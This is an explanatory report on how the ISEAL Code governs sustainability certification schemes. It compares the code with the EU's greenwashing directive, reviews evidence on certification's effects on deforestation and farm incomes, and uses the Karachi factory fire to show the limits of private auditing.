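A scheme owner that wants more distance from oversight can rely on an accreditation body, which must conform to ISO/IEC 17011, the international standard on how such bodies should work (7.21). The standard does not apply to other kinds of overseer. Some schemes instead accept a certification company's accreditation for a similar standard as evidence of its competence (7.22). If a shrimp scheme accepts accreditation for a farmed salmon standard, for example, the company must regularly audit itself against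 the shrimp scheme's scope, and the scheme owner must take extra steps to ensure that the company's auditors know about shrimp.

The 2018 code required the scheme owner's senior managers to review the performance of the whole assurance system at least once a year. The present code's general rule is that each part of a scheme must be reviewed at least every five years (2.8). Annual self-audits by the certification companies make up for some of the difference, but a company is unlikely to report that the scheme has too many lenient auditors and that it is one of them.

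### What outsiders can see

Clause 7.23 lists twelve kinds of information that the scheme owner must make public. Most concern the system, including its structure, the assessment methods, the approved certification companies, and the consequences of different levels of non-conformity. The owner must also publish a current list of clients, with the scope and any expiry date of their certificates, and a list of clients that left the scheme in the past five years.

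The code requires much less disclosure about what an auditor found. The scheme owner must publish basic information about the results, but the minimum for each client is its assurance status. The guidance recommends disclosing the nature of non-conformities and the corrective action, but allows the scheme to omit non-conformities that a client mitigates before the certification decision.

A villager could therefore learn that the farm has a certificate until 2029 and never hear about the antibiotic. Keeping mistakes private may make farms less inclined to hide them from the auditor, but a reader who sees only a list of successful clients cannot tell a demanding auditor from a lenient one. Even a count of non-conformities per audit for each certification company would help, but the ISEAL Code does not require it.

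### Complaints

The villagers can complain through the scheme's dispute resolution system, which must be open to everyone with an interest (3.5). It must accept complaints about clients, certification companies and the scheme itself, including complaints about decisions to certify. It must also protect a complainant's identity on request or when otherwise prudent, which matters if the farm is the village's main employer.

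Whoever receives the complaint must investigate it within a defined time, take or assign any necessary corrective action, and at least tell the complainant the decision (3.6). A complaint that the certification company cannot resolve goes to the oversight body and then to the scheme owner. The scheme must keep records for five years and regularly publish a summary of concluded complaints and what it did about them. In version 1.1, ISEAL added guidance that acknowledges outside resources on dispute resolution.

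The complaints route ends with the scheme owner, even when the complaint is about the scheme owner. The clauses require impartial handling but not an outside arbitrator. They also let the scheme set the time limits, so if its procedure allows a year, the villagers could wait a year for an answer without any breach of the ISEAL Code.

### What the label may claim

If the farm passes, it will want to advertise that. Chapter 8 covers claims, meaning promotional communications about sustainability, including logos and statements about certification. The scheme owner lists the claims it allows (8.1) and approves their use or delegates the approval (8.5).

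Allowed claims must be clear, relevant and accurate (8.2). They must match what the standard covers, how the scheme checks it, and what the scheme's monitoring shows. If the shrimp standard covers water and antibiotics but not wages, the farm cannot call its shrimp "fair". "Saves the mangroves" would need evidence that mangroves do better because of the scheme, so it is harder to justify than "certified to the shrimp standard". Clause 8.3 requires the scheme owner to define the information that determines when a client can make each claim, taking account of the client's audit results and other evidence.

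Shrimp from several farms may end up in one freezer. If the scheme traces products through the supply chain, it must choose a system suited to its claims and publish a summary of its controls (8.4). Shrimp labelled as coming from certified farms needs stricter separation than shrimp labelled only as supporting those farms. Shoppers and others must also be able to find supporting information about the claims (8.6).

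The scheme owner must monitor the market for misuse, investigate the cases it finds and have a procedure for withdrawing permission (8.7). It must also check that suspended and former clients have stopped using the label. Anyone can report misuse, and the scheme must publish how to do so, along with its rules for claims (8.8). These duties rely on contracts and trademarks, so they give the scheme little power over a company that creates its own label.

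### Where European law is stricter

The European Union now regulates such logos. *New EU greenwashing law makes sustainable shopping easier*, from the European Environmental Bureau, a network of environmental groups, reports that the EU has 230 ecolabels and that almost half have very weak verification or none. Under *Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024), which has applied since 27 September 2026, companies may show consumers a sustainability label only if it is based on a certification scheme or comes from a public authority. This rule covers voluntary marks that promote a product, process or business by its environmental or social characteristics.

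The Directive sets conditions for what counts as a certification scheme. Several resemble ISEAL's requirements, but the two differ in how much they demand.

| Subject | Directive 2024/825 | ISEAL Code |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks compliance | A third party independent of both the scheme owner and the trader | The scheme owner's choice, which can include its own staff |
| Who can join | All traders willing and able to comply, on transparent, fair and non-discriminatory terms | Published criteria, with reasons for any restrictions |
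| Writing the requirements | Consultation with relevant experts and stakeholders | Public consultation rounds, published responses and a balanced decision-making body |
| Breaches | Procedures for non-compliance, including suspension or withdrawal of the label | Similar, with time limits and verification of corrections |
| Checks on the auditor | Competence and independence based on recognised standards and procedures | A separate oversight mechanism with power to act |
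| Publication | The scheme's terms and requirements | Also lists of clients, their status and summaries of complaints |

The largest difference is over who checks compliance. The European Commission's *Questions & Answers* (2026), a guide without legal force, explains that the scheme owner and the third party must be separate legal entities, even if an international standard would allow them to be the same. The shrimp scheme could follow clause 7.20, send its own staff to the farms, and still have an unlawful label. Two legal entities can belong to the same parent company, so legal separation alone does not prove that the third party is independent. Its independence must also be based on recognised standards, such as ISO 17065 for certification companies.

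The Directive does not specify who pays the auditor either, and it does not require the scheme owner to be independent of the company that uses the label. According to the European Commission, a supermarket could run its own scheme and put the label on its own shrimp, as long as the scheme is open to competitors on fair terms and a separate third party checks compliance.

The Directive's rule on open access is also stricter than ISEAL's. The ISEAL Code requires scheme owners to explain restrictions on who can join, whereas the Directive requires them to admit every trader willing and able to comply. A scheme that fails ISEAL's evaluation may lose a membership status, but under the Directive national authorities can act against a company that shows consumers an unlawful label, without having to prove that the label affected anyone's purchase.

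The ISEAL Code demands more than the Directive on other points. The Directive sets no minimum consultation period and no duty to answer comments, so a week of consultation with a few experts and campaigners might satisfy it. It also doesn't require a scheme to publish audit results, handle complaints from villagers or show that the scheme does any good. The Directive covers only what companies tell consumers, while ISEAL's rules also cover claims between businesses, such as those a farm makes when selling to a processor.

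ISEAL's *Comparative Analysis of the EU Empowering Consumers Directive* compares the Directive with the ISEAL Code and, according to MSC's *Empowering Consumers Directive*, found close alignment with the Directive's objectives. That is plausible, since both aim at trustworthy claims, but a scheme can share the Directive's objectives and still fail its test of independence.

No public body approves schemes in advance under the Directive. The company using the label has to read the scheme's public terms and check that they meet the conditions. *Brussels has a one-legged plan to fight greenwashing* (Gros, 2026) argues that companies can no longer make unfounded environmental claims but have no clear way of proving that their claims are true. This objection is stronger against the rules on other green claims than against those on labels, where the Directive at least defines an acceptable scheme.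 Still, a small shrimp importer may find it hard to judge whether an auditor on another continent is independent.

Enforcement depends on national law, and some countries were late in passing it. Jones Day's *EU Commission Pushes for Transposition of the EmpCo Directive* reports that the Commission sent formal notices on 28 May 2026, when Germany had already changed its law and France's bill was still before parliament. Belgium adopted its law in July, according to Linklaters' *The Directive on Empowering Consumers for the Green Transition*.

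The Directive has no transition period for products already on sale, so a frozen-food packet printed in 2025 has to comply too. The Commission suggests covering an unlawful label with a sticker. According to the law firm CMS, the Commission's guide, updated on 21 September, allows authorities to consider whether a correction would be disproportionately expensive or cause unnecessary environmental harm. An authority could therefore decide not to make a shop throw away edible shrimp because of the logo on the packet.

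## How must a scheme show that it works, and what have studies found?

Chapters 1 and 5 of the ISEAL Code require a scheme owner to state what it expects to change and to collect evidence on whether that happens, because passing audits doesn't show that a scheme works. A shrimp farm could pass every audit while the village wells stay salty, either because the standard limits the wrong pollutant or because the farm already met every requirement before the scheme existed. The code's term for collecting this evidence is "monitoring, evaluation and learning", or impact monitoring for short.

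### Stating what should change

Under clause 1.1, the scheme owner must document the outcomes and impacts it wants, the activities that should bring them about, and the causal pathways from those activities to the results. It must also identify the major assumptions in those pathways. ISEAL's *Understanding the impacts of sustainability systems* describes outcomes as short- and medium-term results and impacts as long-term changes. The guidance recommends using a theory of change, a written account of how a programme's activities should lead to its results, but allows other formats.

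Forest certification provides a short example. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) has a standard for forest management, and independent certification companies check forests against it. Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter (2015), in *Does Eco-certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?*, describe how its advocates expect it to work, which comes down to four steps:

1. A certificate lets buyers and lenders tell well-managed forests from others.
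2. Some of them prefer certified producers, who get better prices or easier access to markets and credit.
3. Forest managers improve their practices to gain these benefits, or keep up good practices so as not to lose them.
4. Better management means that less forest disappears.

Any of these steps could fail. Buyers may like the label but refuse to pay extra for it, or the extra money may not cover the audit. The weakest step is probably the third, which assumes that managers who seek a certificate have to change something to get it. Certification costs least for a manager whose forest already meets the standard. If only such managers apply, the forests will be managed much as they would have been without the scheme, however much extra buyers pay. Advocates can reply that the reward stops good managers from lowering their standards, but that also needs evidence.

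Clause 1.2 also requires the owner to assess the scheme's possible harmful side effects, with input from people the scheme could affect. The owner must review this assessment and the scheme's causal pathways at least every five years (1.3). No clause explicitly requires the owner to publish its list of assumptions, so outsiders may not see them until the scheme publishes a study of them.

### What the scheme has to study

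The scheme owner needs a framework that covers the objectives, topics and scope of its impact monitoring, and how it will use and publish the findings (5.1). Clause 5.2 sets six topics that every scheme must include. The questions in the table are examples for the hypothetical shrimp scheme.

| Required topic | A question the shrimp scheme might ask |
|---|---|
| Whether parts of the scheme work as intended | Do two auditors reach the same result on the same farm? |
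| Whether clients improve | Do certified farms release less nitrogen than they used to? |
| Unintended negative effects | Do small farms lose buyers because they cannot afford an audit? |
| Whether the scheme contributes to its intended results | Are wells near certified farms less salty because of the scheme? |
| Whether the causal pathways and assumptions hold | Did farms have to change anything to get certified? |
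| Differences by gender and/or other relevant groups | Do women who own farms benefit as much as men? |

Within five years, the owner must publish at least one output on each topic. Some of the work, and some of the published outputs, must use methods that help to assess how far the scheme caused the observed changes. The code does not specify how much of the work must do this, on which topics or by what method, so a comparison group is not compulsory. The scheme's own staff can do the research, and a review of existing studies can count as an output. ISEAL advises elsewhere that independent field research is usually the best way to evaluate long-term effects, but an evaluator could not fail a scheme for ignoring that advice.

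The rules on reporting are stricter. Each published output must describe negative as well as positive findings, the method and data, any limitations and any recommendations for improvement (5.3). Peer review is optional. The owner should aim to cover every part of the scheme and every place it operates, and must justify what it leaves out (5.4). Research that involves individuals must follow ethics guidelines (5.5).

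A scheme's owner could still shelve a disappointing study, but clause 5.7 makes this harder by requiring the owner to publish information about planned and ongoing work as well as the results. If the shrimp scheme's owner announces a study of well water and never publishes the results, a campaigner can ask what happened to it. At least every two years, the owner must also publish a summary of its findings and a management response that explains what it has changed or will change.

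The scheme owner must report the findings to the board, senior managers and standards committee at least once a year, and must use them to improve the scheme (5.6). The findings are also part of the evidence for each review of the standard (6.15). However, no clause sets a minimum effect that a scheme must have. A scheme that finds it has made no difference must publish that finding and respond to it, but it can go on certifying. ISEAL would struggle to set a minimum, since fisheries and gold mines have no common measure of success.

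### Why a comparison group is needed

If a scheme's clients clear far less forest than they did ten years ago, that doesn't show the scheme works, because other producers may have cut back just as much. *Zero-deforestation commitments in Indonesia's palm oil sector achieve high compliance* (Stigler, Grabs and colleagues, 2026) found almost exactly this pattern when it examined palm oil companies' own pledges to stop producing or buying palm oil from newly deforested land. The pledges were not an ISEAL scheme, but the study clearly illustrates the problem.

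Stigler and colleagues linked each concession, an area where companies may establish plantations, to the company that owned the mill it supplied. They then compared the average yearly rate at which oil palm replaced forest before the pledges with the rate after companies had fully implemented them.

| Concessions linked to | Number | 2001–2012 | 2018–2020 | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
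| A company with a pledge | 328 | 7.10% | 0.48% | −6.62 |
| A company without one | 164 | 7.12% | 0.62% | −6.50 |

Companies with a pledge could truthfully report a fall of more than 90%. But the fall was nearly as large without a pledge, and the difference between the two changes is only

−6.62 − (−6.50) = −0.12 percentage points a year,

which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Stigler and colleagues concluded that suppliers mostly complied with the pledges but that the pledges had no additional effect. They attribute the general fall to economic and policy conditions that made clearing forest harder and less attractive. An AI developer that keeps to its own safety framework might likewise have behaved the same way without it.

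This method, called difference-in-differences, relies on the assumption that both groups would have followed the same trend if neither had made a pledge. The earlier trends supported that assumption for concessions grouped by mill owner, but not for concessions grouped by the refining company that bought the oil. The comparison by refining company, which also found no significant effect, is therefore less reliable.

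Certification is also hard to evaluate because producers choose whether to apply. In Mexico, early efforts to promote FSC certification focused on forests that were already well managed. The certified forests that Blackman and colleagues studied averaged about 19,200 hectares, against 3,200 for uncertified ones. They were also farther from cities and had fewer people living nearby, which normally means less clearing with or without certification.

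Researchers can reduce this bias by matching each certified forest with similar uncertified ones. Matching cannot correct for unrecorded differences, such as the manager's skill. Following each forest over time helps with those that stay constant. But if a manager becomes keener on conservation and applies for a certificate in the same year, that change would still bias the results.

### Palm oil in Indonesia

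The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO) runs the main certification scheme for palm oil. It was an ISEAL member in 2017, when Carlson, Heilmayr and colleagues published the best-known evaluation of the scheme's effects, *Effect of oil palm sustainability certification on deforestation and fire in Indonesia*. They used satellite data from 2001 to 2015 on 2,331 plantations, 163 of which they classed as certified. They matched certified plantations with similar uncertified ones, followed each plantation over time, and counted land as forest if trees covered more than 90% of it.

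After entering the certification process, the certified plantations lost 6.6% of their forest a year. Carlson and colleagues estimate that the plantations would otherwise have lost 9.8%, so certification reduced the rate by about a third. By 2015 certification had saved about 21 square kilometres of forest, while the same plantations had lost 91 since starting the process. Most had little forest left when they joined, and by 2015 they contained less than 1% of the forest remaining on Indonesian oil palm plantations.

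A simple comparison would have suggested the opposite, because certified plantations lost 84% of their forest between 2000 and 2015, while uncertified ones lost 38%. But about 97% of the clearing on certified plantations happened before they declared their intention to certify. Selection can therefore make a scheme look either better or worse than it is.

The scheme may also have caused some of the early clearing, because a company that expects restrictions has a reason to clear land first. When Carlson and colleagues matched plantations only on data up to 2003, before the RSPO existed, they found that clearing four to eight years before certification was 36% higher than expected. In that analysis, the later reduction shrank to 20% and was no longer statistically significant. They treat deliberate early clearing as speculative, since the pattern could also come from the normal development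 of a plantation before its mill opens. Clause 5.2 still requires a scheme to look for this kind of side effect.

Other results were less favourable. The researchers found no significant effect on clearing in peatland forests, although the sample was too small to rule one out. Certified plantations had fewer fires, but the gap had opened years before certification, so it cannot be attributed to the scheme. The reduction in clearing was 40% in Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo, and undetectable in Sumatra, where certified plantations had even less forest left. The reduction also disappeared when the researchers used looser definitions of forest.

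The rules may have allowed some of the clearing. The RSPO's standard at the time protected primary forest and land of high conservation value, but growers could still convert some logged or degraded forest. In *Study RSPO certification prunes deforestation in Indonesia but not by much* (2017), the lead researcher, Kimberly Carlson, told Mongabay that the standard was not enough for companies that had promised zero deforestation, though she did not think buyers should abandon the RSPO for something else. The RSPO added stronger rules against deforestation in late 2018, after the period this study covers.

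A study of plantations alone can also miss clearing that moves to other land. According to Stigler and colleagues, other research has found that clearing outside Indonesia's official forest area offset the reductions under the RSPO. If a scheme protects one forest and growers clear another instead, its clients' records improve while the total loss may stay the same.

### Forests in Mexico and elsewhere

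The FSC was an ISEAL member when Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter (2018) published the final version of their Mexican study. They found no detectable effect of certification on deforestation, even after testing for effects at different times and in different groups of forests. Their 2015 working paper used yearly satellite data from 2001 to 2012 on 64 forests that held a certificate at some point and 2,946 that never did. Matching reduced the sample to the 205 most comparable forests.

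The study detected no effect, but the true effect may not have been zero. The matched forests lost an average of only 0.11% of their area a year, so certification had little clearing to prevent. The estimated effect was an increase in clearing of 0.03 percentage points a year, with a standard error of about the same size. The approximate 95% range therefore runs from 0.03 points less clearing to 0.09 points more. Certification could have reduced clearing by about a quarter or increased it by about four-fifths without the study detecting an effect.

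Still, one would expect this result if the certificates went mainly to managers who had little to change. Earlier work by Blackman and others supports this explanation. They examined more than 1,000 corrective action requests, the changes that auditors demand, from 35 Mexican forests. Most requests concerned minor procedural issues, and they focused more on social, economic and legal matters than on forest conditions. Mexico may not be typical, however, because Newsom and Hewitt (2005) found that most requests from 129 certified forests in 21 countries demanded substantive changes on the ground.

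FSC certification had better results in Kalimantan. Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak (2015), in *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia*, compared villages in certified and uncertified logging concessions between 2000 and 2008. They estimate that certification reduced deforestation by 5 percentage points and the incidence of air pollution by 31%, but increased forest perforation (holes in otherwise intact forest) by an average of 4 square kilometres. If this were a scheme owner's own study, publishing only the first two figures would breach clause 5.3.

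Satellite images don't show everything a forest standard might achieve. Logging roads let hunters into remote areas, so a forest can lose its animals even when its trees remain. In *FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC*, Zwerts and colleagues (2024) describe how certified companies close old roads, ban the transport of wild meat, give workers other sources of meat and send out rangers. They found more mammals in certified concessions than in non-certified ones, including large species and those most in need of conservation. The FSC was an ISEAL member then too. The causal pathway is more convincing than in the Mexican case because the companies took specific steps against a known threat. Even so, a company willing to pay for rangers might have hired some without a certificate.

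The FSC lists the Mexican study in its public research portal. The reporting duties in chapter 5 cover a scheme's own monitoring and the research it commissions, so a scheme can follow them without publicising an outsider's critical study. The scheme would still have to consider outside research when it next reviewed its standard.

### Farm incomes and wages

Many agricultural schemes promise to improve the lives of farmers and workers. *The effectiveness of agricultural certification in developing countries* (Oya, Schaefer and Skalidou, 2018) reviewed research published between 1990 and 2016. It used 43 quantitative studies that made some attempt to control for selection, and 136 qualitative studies to find out what helped or hindered the schemes. None of the quantitative studies was a randomised trial, and many had a high risk of bias.

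The longer report behind the article, Oya, Schaefer and colleagues' *Effects of certification schemes for agricultural production on socio-economic outcomes* (2017), gives the pooled results as standardised differences. A standardised difference is the gap between the certified and uncertified averages divided by the typical spread of the outcome.

| Outcome | Studies pooled | Standardised difference (95% range) | Result |
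|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 4 | 0.28 (0.09 to 0.49) | Higher |
| Income from the certified crop | 10 | 0.22 (0.03 to 0.41) | Higher |
| Total household income | 8 | 0.13 (−0.06 to 0.32) | Unclear |
| Workers' wages | 8 | −0.26 (−0.46 to −0.06) | Lower |
| Crop yields | 5 | −0.42 (−1.23 to 0.39) | Unclear |
| Children's schooling | 5 | 0.12 (0.01 to 0.24) | More |

The report also gives these results as percentages, with prices 14% higher, crop income 11% higher and wages 13% lower. These are easy to misread. Oya and colleagues warn that they are statistical constructs, and the published figures fit the formula

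*d* / √(*d*² + 4),

where *d* is the standardised difference. For prices, 0.28 / √(0.28² + 4) is about 0.14. A worker who would earn $100 on an uncertified farm should not therefore expect exactly $87 on a certified one. For an estimate in ordinary percentages, Meemken (2020), in *Do smallholder farmers benefit from sustainability standards?*, pooled 97 studies and found that certified farmers received prices 20–30% higher.

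Crop income can rise without making a family noticeably better off. If coffee provides 40% of a household's income and certification raises coffee income by 10%, total income rises by only 4%. The family might also have earned money elsewhere in the time it spent on record-keeping or extra weeding. The pooled estimate of certification's effect on yields is negative, but too uncertain to support a general claim in either direction. ISEAL states that research shows certification can raise yields, which may be true of particular crops and places.

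The result on wages is the most troubling, but it does not prove that certification lowers pay. Certified farms may be in poorer areas, or too small to pay what a large plantation does. Evidensia's *How are sustainability standards driving real-world change?* gives a more positive picture, citing studies that found better wages and working conditions, particularly on large farms and in cooperatives. Both findings could be right. Oya and colleagues note that researchers and schemes often overlook people who work for small farmers, and an auditor can check one plantation's payroll more easily than the cash payments of 500 smallholders.

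More than half of the studies in the review were about Fairtrade, whose international body was an ISEAL member. The rest covered various schemes, including organic certification, so the pooled figures do not describe ISEAL members alone. Oya and colleagues found it hard to tell whether any scheme performed better than the others.

Newer work has not removed the uncertainty. Evidensia's *Do sustainability standards improve smallholder livelihoods?* summarises a 2026 review by D'Annolfo and Demaria of 26 studies from Ghana and Vietnam, covering schemes that include Fairtrade and the Rainforest Alliance, both ISEAL members. The review concluded that standards can raise income, which would be true even if a scheme helped only some farmers.

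Results may differ between companies that use the same label. *Implementation and effectiveness of corporate-driven smallholder cocoa certification schemes in Indonesia* (Bemelmans and Maertens, 2025) compared three company programmes that all used Rainforest Alliance certification, and examined how the companies' different practices shaped the effects on farmers. An average for the whole label could hide the difference between a company that trains its farmers well and one that mainly wants the logo.

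ISEAL has been involved in collecting and producing some of this evidence. It co-founded and still supports Evidensia, an online library with more than 1,500 items on the effects of schemes and similar tools, although an outside council governs the library. D'Annolfo and Demaria drew their 26 studies from it. Harvey, Black and colleagues' *The Impact of Sustainability Certification Schemes and Labels on Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2025), a map of the available research, lists ISEAL as the affiliation of four of its nine authors. ISEAL's involvement is a reason to prefer reviews that explain how they searched for studies and which ones they left out, but not a reason to dismiss the work. The library also holds unfavourable findings, including the pooled result on wages.

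### Can anyone isolate the effect of the code?

These evaluations compare producers inside a scheme with producers outside it. None of them measures the effect of the ISEAL Code, which applies to scheme owners. Measuring that effect would require comparing schemes that follow the Code with schemes that do not, or comparing a scheme before and after it adopts the Code.

The timing further weakens the link. The Kalimantan forest data end in 2008 and the Mexican data in 2012, the year of the first Assurance Code, so ISEAL's auditing rules could have had little or no influence on those results. The palm oil data run to 2015 but start before the RSPO existed. All of this evidence predates the merged code of 2024.

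According to ISEAL's *Assessing the Impacts of Social and Environmental Standards Systems*, every standard-setting member had already committed to implementing the old Impacts Code, which required public reporting of evaluation results. This commitment may have made schemes easier to study, but it is not evidence that their forests or farmers did better as a result. ISEAL has also pointed to research that links full membership to greater transparency and rigour, which are qualities of a scheme's rules rather than its effects.

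A direct test would be difficult, because the few Code Compliant schemes work in very different industries. Any difference in results between a fishery scheme that follows the code and a coffee scheme that does not would reflect the industries more than the code. A better design would follow the clients of one scheme that had to tighten its auditing to meet the code, for several years before and after the change, and compare them with similar producers whose scheme kept its old rules.

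## Does following the code make a scheme credible in practice?

No study isolates the effect of the ISEAL Code on forests or farm incomes, but the code also has a more modest aim, which is to ensure that people can believe a scheme that follows it. "Credible" can mean that a scheme has sound rules and independent checks, that outsiders trust it, or that its audit results are true (for example, that the fire exits in a certified factory open).

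A label can have one of these without the others. Around 2008, SC Johnson put a leaf logo and the word "Greenlist" on some of its cleaning products. Corporate Knights' *What's in a label?* recounts that the company's own employees had devised the logo for marketing. Three years later the company had to withdraw it and settle two class actions. Shoppers may have trusted the logo, but no independent body stood behind it. By contrast, an outside auditor certified a garment factory in Karachi against a published standard, and the factory burned down three weeks later.

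Rules are the easiest of the three to study, because most schemes publish them online. Checking whether an audit result is true usually requires repeating the audit, which few people do.

### Scoring the rules of 123 eco-labels

In *Correlates of rigorous and credible transnational governance* (2015), the political scientist Hamish van der Ven scored all 123 international eco-labelling organisations he could find in 2013 on how closely they followed best practice. He started from ten existing guidelines, including ISEAL's codes, the WTO's Annex 3 and the UN's guidelines for fish labels. He picked out practices that at least two organisations recommended, and interviewed six experts to help narrow the list to 38. These include publishing all active standards, helping disadvantaged groups take part, and having a documented system of sanctions.

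A label got two points for following a practice fully, one for following it partly and none for ignoring it. Its score is its total divided by the maximum possible for the practices that apply to it. If all 38 apply, the maximum is 76 points, so a label with 41 points scores 41/76, or 0.54.

That is the average. Scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.97, with the FSC scoring highest. Bonsucro, a sugar cane scheme, scored 0.93, the MSC 0.92, and UTZ and the farming scheme LEAF 0.89 each. Scores could vary widely within the same industry. Labels for forest products scored from 0.24 to 0.97, so a shopper can learn very little about wood just from the fact that it has an eco-label.

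Van der Ven then tested which characteristics went with a high score when the others were held constant. The coefficients below show how far the score moves, in standard deviations, when a characteristic rises by one standard deviation. (He transformed the scores first, because they cannot go below zero or above one.)

| Characteristic of the organisation | Coefficient | Link with the score |
|---|---|---|
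| Products on sale in more countries | 0.32 | Higher |
| Private rather than tied to a state | −0.31 | Lower |
| Started or first funded by an environmental group | 0.28 | Higher |
| Registered as a non-profit | 0.15 | Higher |
| More competing standards | −0.11 | Not statistically significant |
| First funded mainly by industry | −0.09 | Not statistically significant |

The last row surprised van der Ven, since much of the earlier literature was deeply sceptical of labels that industry pays for. Despite their overall score, industry-funded labels did worse on involving experts in writing the standard, and on using competent auditors and checking clients thoroughly. He points out that the public seldom examines these things. An industry could therefore fund a label that has a good website and a balanced committee but requires little of the companies it certifies.

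Other researchers have found that who sponsors a label matters. LSE Business Review (2018) describes a study of the rules of 189 eco-labels in OECD countries, which found that industry associations, governments and independent organisations design their labels differently. The article advises shoppers to check who sponsors a label, because that is easier to find out than its rules.

The index measures procedure, mostly as the organisations describe it. Van der Ven collected the data from their public documents and, where something was missing, from emails with their staff. He argues that following best practice is still a good sign of serious intent, because it costs money, invites scrutiny and means giving up some control over the standard. But he accepts that two labels with equal scores could have standards of very different strength, and that a high score does not prove any effect on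 the environment.

### What schemes keep to themselves

*Transparency in transnational governance*, a 2019 article by Philip Schleifer, Matteo Fiorini and Graeme Auld, looked more closely at one part of good practice, publication. It used a United Nations-backed database to examine what 113 voluntary schemes disclose. It distinguished "shallow" disclosure, which covers formal procedures, from "deep" disclosure, which lets an outsider see what happened. The last column of the table compares the article's examples of deep disclosure with the current ISEAL Code, which postdates the article.

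| Area | Shallow | Deep | Does the ISEAL Code now require the deep kind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Who sits on the main governing body | Minutes of its meetings | No |
| Standard-setting | The text of the standard | Comments from consultations | Yes, at least as accurate summaries |
| Checking | Who holds a certificate | Audit reports | No |
| Disputes | The complaints policy | Documents on individual cases | Only a summary of concluded complaints |

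Of the 113 schemes, 54 made no deep disclosures and only two made them in all four areas. More than three-quarters kept their minutes, audit reports and dispute decisions private. Schleifer and colleagues conclude that most schemes publish too little for campaigners, buyers or investors to hold them to account.

ISEAL membership was associated with a score 0.196 higher, plus or minus 0.107 (a 90% range), on a version of the index that runs from 0 to 1 and gives a deep disclosure four times the weight of a shallow one. For a scheme active in all four areas, one more deep disclosure adds 0.2, so a member's typical advantage is about one extra kind of revealing document, such as its audit reports. That is a substantial difference when the median scheme scores only 0.30, but members still leave a good deal undisclosed.

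Schemes with public officials on their main decision-making body also disclosed more, and schemes in crowded markets disclosed less. Seats for non-governmental organisations made no detectable difference. Schleifer and colleagues suggest that organisations with seats may have little reason to give sensitive material to outside critics, or may lack the power to get it published.

### Does ISEAL make its members better?

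Schleifer and colleagues warn against concluding that ISEAL makes schemes more open, because schemes that were already open may have founded or joined it to set themselves apart from secretive rivals. The FSC, which has the highest score on van der Ven's index, helped to found ISEAL and so helped decide what counted as good practice. The index also draws on ISEAL's own codes, and its ten categories mirror the ISEAL Credibility Principles of 2013, so an ISEAL member's score partly reflects how well it meets ISEAL's own standards.

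A scheme's ambitions could also explain both its good practice and its membership. Van der Ven (2019), in *Beyond Greenwash*, argues that labels follow best practice when they "aim big" by seeking large companies as clients and a presence in many markets. Large clients attract critical journalists and campaigners, so the label has more to lose from a scandal. As it grows, it brings more groups into its decisions, and its leaders come to take those groups' expectations seriously. It also earns more, so it can afford to do the work properly.

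The book tests this on four fish-farming labels and four carbon labels, using interviews and documents. The Aquaculture Stewardship Council and Best Aquaculture Practices aimed to certify suppliers to large multinational retailers. They followed best practice more closely than Friend of the Sea and Naturland, which had aimed at smaller firms in domestic markets. Among the carbon labels, the CarbonNeutral Company and Enviro-Mark Solutions sought large firms in global markets and followed best practice more closely than two labels with a narrower regional focus. If van der Ven is right, big buyers would have pushed some of these schemes towards good practice even without ISEAL.

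Schleifer and colleagues tried to control for a scheme's capacity and still found a link with ISEAL. But they measured capacity by whether a scheme had local offices, which is a crude proxy for the size of its clients and the scrutiny it faces. They also combined full and associate members in one variable, so they could not separate the effect of passing ISEAL's evaluation from that of joining. Both datasets each cover a single point in time, so they cannot show whether schemes changed after they joined.

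ISEAL membership probably has some effect of its own, since a scheme has to correct the non-conformities that an evaluator finds. But the schemes most willing to be evaluated probably have the least to correct, so the raw difference between members and other schemes almost certainly overstates that effect.

### The factory in Karachi

Ali Enterprises made jeans and other clothes in Karachi, mainly for the German discount chain KiK. On 20 August 2012 it received a certificate for SA8000, a standard on working conditions owned by Social Accountability International (SAI), a New York non-profit. On 11 September the factory caught fire. Counts of the dead range from just over 250 to nearly 300.

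Walsh and Greenhouse (2012) reported in the *New York Times* that many of the workers were trapped behind locked exits. Two inspectors had visited in August and found that the factory met international standards in nine areas, including health and safety. Survivors also described barred windows. One, Shahzad Ali, told the Clean Clothes Campaign, a network that campaigns for garment workers, about jumping 30 to 40 feet from a mezzanine window to escape. Aleem Ahmed, who had worked there for five years, said that fire extinguishers appeared only on days when auditors came.

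On paper, the scheme had every part an ISEAL scheme should have. SAI owned the standard. The Italian certification company RINA was the assurance provider and used a subcontractor to do the audit. An accreditation agency, Social Accountability Accreditation Services, oversaw RINA. SAI was also a founding member of ISEAL.

ISEAL's older code covered how SAI wrote its standard. ISEAL did not publish a code on auditing until 2012, the year of the Karachi fire. The fire is therefore poor evidence on whether ISEAL's auditing rules work, but it is better evidence on the model those rules later described, in which a private auditor, overseen by an accreditation body, issues a certificate.

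RINA (2018) maintains that its two-stage audit was satisfactory and that the factory complied with SA8000 at the time. In its view, evidence collected after the fire suggests that the factory no longer complied when the fire broke out. This could be partly true, since exits can be locked and extinguishers removed within a day. But it is a weak defence of the certificate, because if a factory can go from compliant to deadly in a few weeks, a buyer can learn almost nothing from a certificate about conditions on the next shift.RINA's explanation is also less plausible for barred windows, which take longer to install than a padlock on a door and are harder for an auditor to overlook.

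In 2020 a Pakistani court convicted two men of starting the fire deliberately, but arson would not explain why so many people could not get out.

Had the present ISEAL Code applied, it would have caught some of the problems and missed others.

| Problem in Karachi | What the present code requires |
|---|---|
| A subcontractor carried out the audit | The certification company stays responsible for the quality of work it outsources (7.13) |
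| Extinguishers reportedly appeared only for auditors | Rules on how often and how intensively to audit (7.3), but no duty to make unannounced visits |
| Workers knew about the dangers | A method for consulting stakeholders during an audit (7.3) and a confidential route for complaints (3.5) |
| Campaigners could not see what the auditors had found | Publication of the factory's certification status, but not of the audit report (7.23) |

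Clean Clothes Campaign's *Factory certification body fails to assist victims of Karachi factory fire* reports that, a month after the fire, five labour organisations called on SAI and its accreditation agency to release information about the factory. In Clean Clothes Campaign's *Fire kills 286*, Deborah Lucchetti of the campaign's Italian branch accuses SAI of hiding behind a "veil of secrecy". Even clause 7.23 would not have required SAI to release the audit report.

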